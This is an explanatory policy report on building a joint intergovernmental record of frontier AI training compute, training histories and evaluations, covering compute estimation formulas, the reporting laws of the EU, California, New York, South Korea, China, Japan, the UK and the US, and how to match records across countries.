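# Pooling AI development records and evaluation data across governments

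## What a joint record would contain and what it would be for

A joint record of AI development would give several governments shared access to information about the most capable AI systems. It would cover how much computing power went into each system, how the developer trained it, and what testers found. Companies, cloud providers, national regulators and government testing bodies each hold part of this information, and nobody holds all of it. The closest commitment so far is a voluntary declaration led by France, which Canada joined in November 2026. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories will work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format for comparing models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed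 the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among those that had not signed.

### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly defines it as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced ones. Because the standard rises as newer models improve, a model can drop out of the category within a year or two without changing.

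Developers produce such a model in a training run, during which software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) as it processes a large body of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds general capabilities. Small experimental runs may come before it. Later training stages usually follow, such as fine-tuning on narrower data, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that score well. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. A checkpoint allows training to resume after a fault, but it is also a working model, so a single product name can cover many versions with different abilities.

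Training takes place on a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing hardware that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, developers mostly keep a cluster inside one large data centre, because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run evaluations, and so do testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The two institutes that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White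 House*. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the network's work so far as sharing knowledge about how to measure and evaluate AI.

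### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation. There are two common ways to estimate the total, and the first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image-generating model with a documented 200,000 chip-hours of use (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran), or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At half the chips' peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. The weak point in this method is the share of peak speed achieved, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and network traffic. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, puts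 the usual share for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

The second method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. JAX's tutorial *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6 from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens thus takes roughly 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so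 Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, since the full count would overstate the total.

The two formulas use figures from different documents. Chip-hours appear in cluster logs and cloud invoices, while parameters and tokens appear in the developer's own training files. Someone with both sets can calculate the same total both ways, and a large discrepancy suggests that a stage is missing or mislabelled.

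Much of the case for official records is that developers can make far more accurate estimates than outsiders can when a developer publishes little. The European Commission asks developers for a figure that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. Epoch AI, which makes its estimates from outside, grades them by confidence. The 90 per cent interval is a factor of 3 either way in the best grade and a factor of 31 in the worst, which includes GPT-4.

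Confusion over units can also cause errors. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, is a speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the total for a training run and the speed for a cluster's capacity. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, then lists figures that only make sense as totals. A database that merged two countries' forms without checking for this would contain errors from the start.

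### Why laws use compute, and what it misses

Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in some other rules. Compute is attractive partly for practical reasons. It combines the size of the model and the quantity of data in one number, and it can be estimated early. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run, so the European Commission expects an estimate before pre-training begins, while evaluations can't be run until there is a model to test. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters are physical and conspicuous, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

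Compute still doesn't measure what a model can do. Better data, new architectures and more efficient training methods all raise capability at the same compute, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uses distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, need not count the compute that trained the larger one, so the smaller model may have a good deal of ability that its official total does not reflect. Specialised models can also be dangerous at low compute.

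A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimated total above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would then be collecting files on many models that are no longer at the frontier.

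Compute is therefore most defensible as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for this use and against letting compute alone determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A list of FLOP totals in a joint record would help governments choose which models to examine, but they would need other records to understand those models.

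### Three kinds of record

Compute records cover which chips a training run uses, how many, where, for how long and at what share of peak speed. The developer creates the first records when it plans the run, and the data-centre operator or cloud firm adds logs and invoices as the run proceeds. One arrangement in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief would link these two sources from the start. Developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check that notification before granting access to the chips.

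Training records describe what the developer did with the hardware. They cover the data, the number of parameters and tokens, the order of the training stages, the checkpoints and any merging of one model's parameters into another's. Only the developer can create most of these records, and it keeps adding to them after release for as long as it updates the model.

Evaluation records come from the developer's own testers, outside firms and testing institutes, before and after release. A useful record gives the score, the checkpoint tested, the safeguards in place and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and extra training that testers used to bring out the model's full ability. These details vary a lot. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that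 developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

### One model, three countries

In this invented example, which uses small numbers to simplify the arithmetic, a developer based in country A pre-trains a model there on 10,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent of peak for two million seconds (about 23 days), so pre-training uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A subsidiary in country B then does the later training on 5,000 of the same chips, for the same time and at the same share of peak, which adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cloud firm based in country C owns both data centres and hosts the finished model for customers. Country A's testing institute examines a checkpoint from partway through the later training, with safeguards removed, while country B's institute tests the released version with its safeguards on.

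| Record | Who creates it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for pre-training | Developer and cloud firm | Both firms; A's regulator, if A's law requires a report |
| Compute for later training | Subsidiary and cloud firm | Both firms; B's regulator, if B's law requires a report |
| Data, training stages, checkpoints | Developer and subsidiary | The developer's own systems |
| Pre-release evaluation | A's institute | A's government and the developer |
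| Post-release evaluation | B's institute | B's government, the developer and perhaps the public |
| Logs of which version customers used | Cloud firm and developer | Both firms |

Country C, where the cloud firm has its head office, may receive nothing. Only the developer can see every stage, and even it may not see everything a testing institute writes for its own government.

A government can also stop its testers from publishing their results. In June 2026 US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while it continued to evaluate models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documentation for several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the UK's AISI and none discovered by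 CAISI, although the two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing.

### Decisions that need more than one holder's records

The simplest case is a legal threshold. Suppose that A and B each require a report on any run above 10²⁵ FLOP on their own territory. Neither run in the example reaches that figure, yet the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The European rule avoids this problem by making the developer count all its training stages together, but a regulator that wanted to check the developer's sum would still need compute records from both places. It would especially need them when the total is this close to the threshold, because with a 30 per cent margin the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵, which could put it above or below the threshold.

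Comparing risk findings is harder. If A's institute reports that the model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack and B's reports that it refuses to, both may be right, because they tested different checkpoints under different conditions. A third government that saw only the two headline findings might conclude that one institute was incompetent, or choose the answer it preferred. To understand why the findings differ, it would need both institutes' evaluation records and the developer's training record, which shows what changed between the two checkpoints.

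Incident investigators also need to know which version of a model was involved. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training through all the provider's later changes. That is sensible for assigning legal duties, but too broad for an investigator who wants to know whether a fault was present in the version that testers examined or came with a later update. To trace a harmful act to a checkpoint, the investigator has to match the host's logs to the developer's list of versions, and then to any tests of that version. If the harm occurs in one country and the logs are held in another, the investigator needs cooperation from several record holders before starting the analysis.

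The last use is checking compliance with an international agreement. No binding agreement limits frontier training today, but there are proposals for one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes basing national rules on compute thresholds and modelling international ones on nuclear inspection and non-proliferation. Such an agreement would need records of both computing capacity and its use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions thresholds that could trigger scrutiny, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster at the first threshold, running at 40 per cent of peak, would pass the second in about three days. A chip inventory would therefore show only what a state could train, and checking compliance would also require records, verified in some way, of the training it had carried out.

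All four uses depend on pooling doing more good than harm, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as location or computing capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through compute. A joint record would put such facts before more officials in more countries. Most of its contents would also begin as declarations by the firms and states under scrutiny, and officials could not tell from the record alone that a training run had gone undeclared. Governments could therefore give away real secrets and still trust the record more than they should. Can they build a record that is detailed enough to support these decisions and checked well enough to be trusted,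 without exposing what its contributors most need to protect?

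## Listing the compute and training records that already exist

Governments starting a joint record now would begin with what developers already file with them, which includes little about compute. Several laws define which developers they cover by FLOP, but of the laws in the table below, only the European Union's gives officials a clear right to the figure itself. Training records are even scarcer, since most regulators either receive a summary or have to request the underlying file.

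| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What the developer reports | To whom | When | What is public | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notification | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or high-impact capabilities shown in other ways | Evidence that the model meets the condition | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will | List of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
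| EU: documentation | Any general-purpose model, with 10²³ FLOP as an indicator | Technical file, including compute, training time and data | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Summary of training content | As above |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; incidents within 15 days | Safety framework and transparency report | 1 January 2026 |
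| New York | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | As in California, plus a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Minister of Science and ICT | After taking the required measures | No general duty to publish | 22 January 2026 |
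| China | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Algorithm type, self-assessment, security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Algorithms within ten working days of launch; generative services in practice before launch | Lists of filed algorithms and services | 1 March 2022 (algorithms); 15 August 2023 (generative services) |
| Japan | None | Cooperation with government measures | Central government | No fixed time | No required filing | 1 September 2025 |
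| UK | None | No general statutory duty | None | None | None | None |
| US federal government | None since January 2025 | No general duty | None | None | None | Order revoked 20 January 2025 |

The table leaves out government contracts and voluntary agreements with testing institutes. Either may give one agency far more information than the statutes do.

### The European Union

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

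The lower of its two compute levels helps to identify a general-purpose model. The European Commission's indicator is training compute above 10²³ FLOP in a model that can generate language, images or video. The Commission describes that amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens if training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The level is only an indicator, so a model above it may still fall outside the definition.

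Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give certain information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, the technical documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the type and origin of the data, the compute, the training time and the energy consumed. These are most of the fields a joint record would need. But the developer keeps the documentation and hands it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare it unless the model presents systemic risk.

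The higher compute level matters for systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers specific to the most advanced models. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. The invented model in the three-country example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore need a notification if its developer offered it in the EU.

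That notification is the closest thing to an official compute record anywhere. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify after the model meets the condition, or after they know that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so a notification can arrive before training ends, and a regulator may hold a record of a model that the developer later abandons. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, but Article 52 itself doesn't specify which fields to include, so one developer could calculate compute from chip-hours and another from parameters and tokens.

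The Commission can also act without waiting for a developer, by designating a model that nobody has notified or one that matches the most advanced models in capability or impact with less compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include parameters, dataset size and compute. The Commission can measure compute directly or infer it from variables such as cost, time and energy. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

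Outsiders will see much less of this. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade-secret protection. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute figures, so a foreign regulator could learn from it that a model is in the category, but not whether its training compute was 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations or fifty times that.

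In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter also send the AI Office a more detailed model report by the time they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report describes the model, how the developer trained it, the risks the developer assessed and its reasons for going ahead. The Commission also accepts other adequate means of showing compliance, so the AI Office may not receive every developer's account in the same form. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

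The largest recent change is in enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with developers informally before 2 August 2026, but has been able to compel them since. Its first tool is a request for documents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, this covers the developer's technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, which could include training logs and cluster records. The office may first talk to the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A developer that refuses, or supplies false information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide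 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so a lack of public news about them is weak evidence that it has sent none. The article also limits requests to information for judging compliance with the Act. An official who wanted the same logs only to help another government would need a different legal basis.

### California and New York

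California's law sets a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The law covers a developer once it begins training with the intention of using that much compute. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

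The law uses compute to decide who must report, but it doesn't require anyone to report compute. A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The report has no field for FLOP, chips, parameters, data or the location of training.

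A regulator elsewhere would take a risk by treating the existence of a report as a crude compute record. Only a model above 10²⁶ operations needs a report, but developers may put the required information inside a larger document such as a system card, the technical description that many of them publish for every major model whatever its compute. A system card with all the right headings is therefore not necessarily a statutory filing.

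The law also requires little disclosure about models that developers don't release. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer could therefore train a model above the threshold, use it for its own research for a year and publish no transparency report. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Those summaries are confidential, and are the only routine filing in which an unreleased model is likely to appear.

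Two smaller provisions may matter more for a joint record. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, so officials could one day seek it. California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. They mostly can't at present, because the figure that determines coverage stays inside the company.

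New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can write one set of documents for both.

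New York, by contrast, will have something like a register of developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The developer renews it every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or the reported information changes. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

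This register lists companies, so a developer with ten frontier models could appear on it only once. It would still help identify which subsidiary belongs to which parent. The New York State Senate also let the office decide the form of the statement and consider further reporting or publication rules where these would help safety and transparency. The office could probably add a compute field without a new statute, although a developer might challenge that in court.

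Neither California nor New York is certain to keep receiving all of these records. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states' acts let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal regime that the state has recognised. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's act does not require this. Illinois has its own law on auditing frontier developers.

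### South Korea, China, Japan and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its Article 32 covers systems above a compute level that the government sets by decree, currently 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way of responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore receives reports on risk management, which may mention compute but are not meant to record it. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so the first filings may be uneven.

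China's filing system is the oldest in the table and has the least to do with compute. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, giving their name, the form of service, its field of application, the algorithm type and a self-assessment. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services with the same public influence have also needed a security assessment. Officials publish lists of what they have accepted.

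Each entry in these lists is a service or an algorithm, so one model may support several registered services, and a service may change models without changing its name. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for internal use without filing anything under them. When the authorities inspect a provider that the rules do cover, it has to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

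An agency may lack the staff to use its powers. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin describe Chinese oversight as scattered among the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the strongest specialists work in private research institutes that can't require a company to open its models or internal logs. A foreign government that wanted China to contribute to a joint record might have to deal with several agencies, none of which held all the information.

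Japan's AI promotion act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, calls on businesses to cooperate with government measures and lets the government investigate problems and give guidance. It sets no compute threshold and no penalty for companies that decline to cooperate. The UK has no general law requiring developers to report training runs, compute or test results. AISI gets access to models by agreement, so the UK may know a great deal about how a model behaves without having a right to know how much compute went into it.

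### The US federal duty that ended

For almost fifteen months, the US federal government had a broader reporting requirement than any in the table. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to require reports about models and the clusters that could train them. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

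The model threshold was 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's parameters, how they protected the training and the parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial safety tests.

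The order covered a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that peak would take 100,000 of the chips in the three-country example, which each peak at 10¹⁵. Running at 40 per cent of peak, they would reach the model threshold in about a month. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even before training anything on it. No law in the table requires such a report.

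In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and clusters under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered the bureau's follow-up questions. Officials could have compared what a company planned in spring with what it reported in autumn. The proposal also raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower installations.

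President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. It had run a pilot survey of companies in 2024, so its files may still contain some answers, though these would describe the companies' plans and clusters as they were two years ago.

Nothing comparable has replaced the order. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord between the White House and leading developers commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers. The US and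 China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In Lee and Hedlin's view, neither government currently receives from its own companies the information it would need to send.

The US Commerce Department's export licensing records cover certain advanced chips bound for certain countries, but not what the buyers train on them.

### Records that only firms hold

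Companies keep much better records than any of these laws collect, because they need them to run the business. The most useful are training logs, in which software records at each step how many tokens the model has processed, how well it is predicting them, which machines have failed and when engineers restarted the job. An inspector with the logs and the number of parameters could calculate the compute used in each stage of training, whereas a filing gives at most the total.

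Checkpoints add the history of the model itself, which can decide whether a legal threshold applies. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the model has become unstable, returns to a checkpoint saved at 4 × 10²⁵, and trains from there with another 7 × 10²⁵. If it reports only the second run, the total is well below 10²⁶. But the finished model also contains the work done before the checkpoint, so its true total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The chips performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which includes the 2 × 10²⁵ from the abandoned run that was discarded. All three numbers are valid measures of different things, and nobody outside the company could tell which one a filing contained.

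Abandoned runs with no successor are harder to find. California's definition covers developers that have begun training a frontier model, but they have to publish a transparency report only when they release it. So a run that fails, or that a developer stops because of alarming results, may leave no public record. Regulators might learn more from some of those runs than from a routine success.

Companies also know how they divide their chips. For any cluster and any month, the account has to balance:

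available chip-hours = training of released models + abandoned and unreleased runs + experiments + service to customers + idle time

A filing under the laws above can at most help with the first term, and the others may be larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in the previous year, and that the final training runs of its released models made up only a minority of its research compute spending. A government that added up every declared run still couldn't explain most of what a big cluster had done. It would need the scheduling records, which show which job ran on each group of chips. Developers have good reason to guard these records, because a competitor could use them to infer a company's research priorities.

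Cloud providers hold some of this information. They know which customer rented which chips, in which region and for how many hours, and they can measure electricity use and network traffic. They usually can't see the data or the model. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips over several weeks suggests training, while many separate short requests suggest a model answering users. Reinforcement learning combines the two patterns because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud firms identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models. It had not finalised that rule either when the executive order was revoked.

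Chip makers' sales records show how many chips of each type were sold and who first bought them. That buyer is often a server manufacturer or distributor that resells the chips, so the maker may know only roughly where they are once they reach a data centre. Governments could combine these records with cloud and developer records to estimate the upper limit of a country's training capacity.

### What outsiders can estimate

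None of the laws in the table requires a developer to publish its training compute. Any public figure for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose parameters remain secret, must therefore be either a voluntary disclosure by the developer or an outside estimate.

Good estimates of training compute are possible when a developer publishes the inputs. Meta published them for both standard formulas with Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with its parameters available for download. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so they must have averaged about 35 per cent of peak. That is within the usual range for large runs, so the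 two sets of figures are consistent.

With a closed model, an analyst may have only a company's announcement that it has opened a cluster of, say, 100,000 chips. Even if the analyst knows that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they must still guess how long the training run lasted, how efficiently the chips worked, and how many of them were used. A 30-day run on half the cluster at 30 per cent of peak speed would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 120-day run on the whole cluster at 50 per cent would take 5.2 × 10²⁶, thirteen times as much. California's threshold lies between the two figures, while the EU's is below both, so this rough estimate could show that the model exceeds the EU threshold but not whether it exceeds California's.

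Analysts can also use the speed and price at which a company serves a model to estimate how many parameters it uses for each token, and compare its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. But the company may have cut its prices to win customers or improved its training methods, and either would distort the estimate. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how complex architectures cause difficulty even for the standard methods, and the need for agreed methods.

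Later training is an especially large gap. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into later training on a smaller model. Outsiders therefore have less reason than they once did to assume that pre-training accounts for most of the compute, or that each new flagship uses more than the last. Analysts can sometimes infer which of two models used more compute from indirect evidence, but they are much less likely to discover how many operations went into reinforcement learning, whether the developer counted synthetic data, or which larger private model helped to train the public one.

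Outside estimates are still worth including in a joint record, particularly for countries that have no reporting law. The record would need to include each estimate's range, date and method, so that officials don't mistake the estimate for a developer's filing and can replace it if the developer reports its own figure.

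## Matching compute and training records from different countries

As in the three-country example, two regulators' records can each fall below a legal threshold that the whole model exceeds. Suppose that a developer pre-trains a larger model in country A on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The chips run at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

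20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a company in country A trains a model using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its subsidiary in country B then trains the model further using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither record reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold used in California, New York and South Korea, but the model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Before adding the two numbers, an official has to establish that they belong to the same model, that the two firms counted the same things, and that nobody has reported either number twice.

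### Identifying the developer, model, run and site

Two countries may record the same AI developer under different names, one using the parent company's name and the other a subsidiary's. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give a national registry their legal name, any aliases and a business registration or tax number. That works well within one country, but a parent and its subsidiary in another country have unrelated numbers. A joint record therefore needs a code that is valid in every country and a link from each subsidiary to its parent. Finance already has such a code, the Legal Entity Identifier, and AI developers could use it too.

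The firm that trained a model may not be the one legally responsible for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that has another firm develop a model on its behalf and then puts it on the EU market is the "provider", the party with the legal duties. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a customer that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider instead. Two regulators could therefore correctly name different firms for the same model, so the joint record needs separate fields for the firm that trained the model and the provider.

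Product names are too broad to identify a model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty under that name by 2024. They propose that developers give every version a unique name. A joint record also needs to name the version that each new one started from. Otherwise, an official in country B can't tell whether the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to the model from country A or to a separate one. Developers could add a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model's parameter file. If two governments have the same hash, they know they are discussing the same file, and neither has to receive it. Different hashes don't necessarily indicate different models, because compressing a model's parameters also changes the hash.

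Before a training run starts, the developer could obtain an identification number for it and pass the number to the cloud provider, which would include it in its own report. The number would stay the same when engineers restart the run after a fault. If they return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently from there, the new attempt would get its own number and a note of the checkpoint it started from. A run split between data centres in two countries needs one number and two site entries, each listing that site's share of the operations. Otherwise, both countries may record the whole run.

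With these fields in place, the two records in the example would look like this:

| Field | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parent company | Subsidiary, linked to the parent |
| Starting version | None | Version 1 |
| Resulting version | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Run and site | Run A1, first data centre | Run B1, second data centre |
| Training stage | Pre-training | Later training |
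| Compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Method | Chips, speed and time | Parameters and tokens |
| Reported by | Developer and cloud provider | Subsidiary |

### Deciding which operations count

Two developers could train identical models and report different compute totals, because the laws require them to count different operations. The European Commission's guidelines have the most detailed counting rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's law has one short provision on the subject.

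| Operation | European Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Modification by another firm | Modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Material changes added to the earlier model's total, with no minimum size |
| Synthetic data | Counted unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
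| Discarded runs | Not counted if they contribute only lessons for staff | Not mentioned |

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce 10 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of those tokens and counted only the compute for that tenth, it would report 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the exception for public data, however, a developer that published its synthetic dataset could apparently leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

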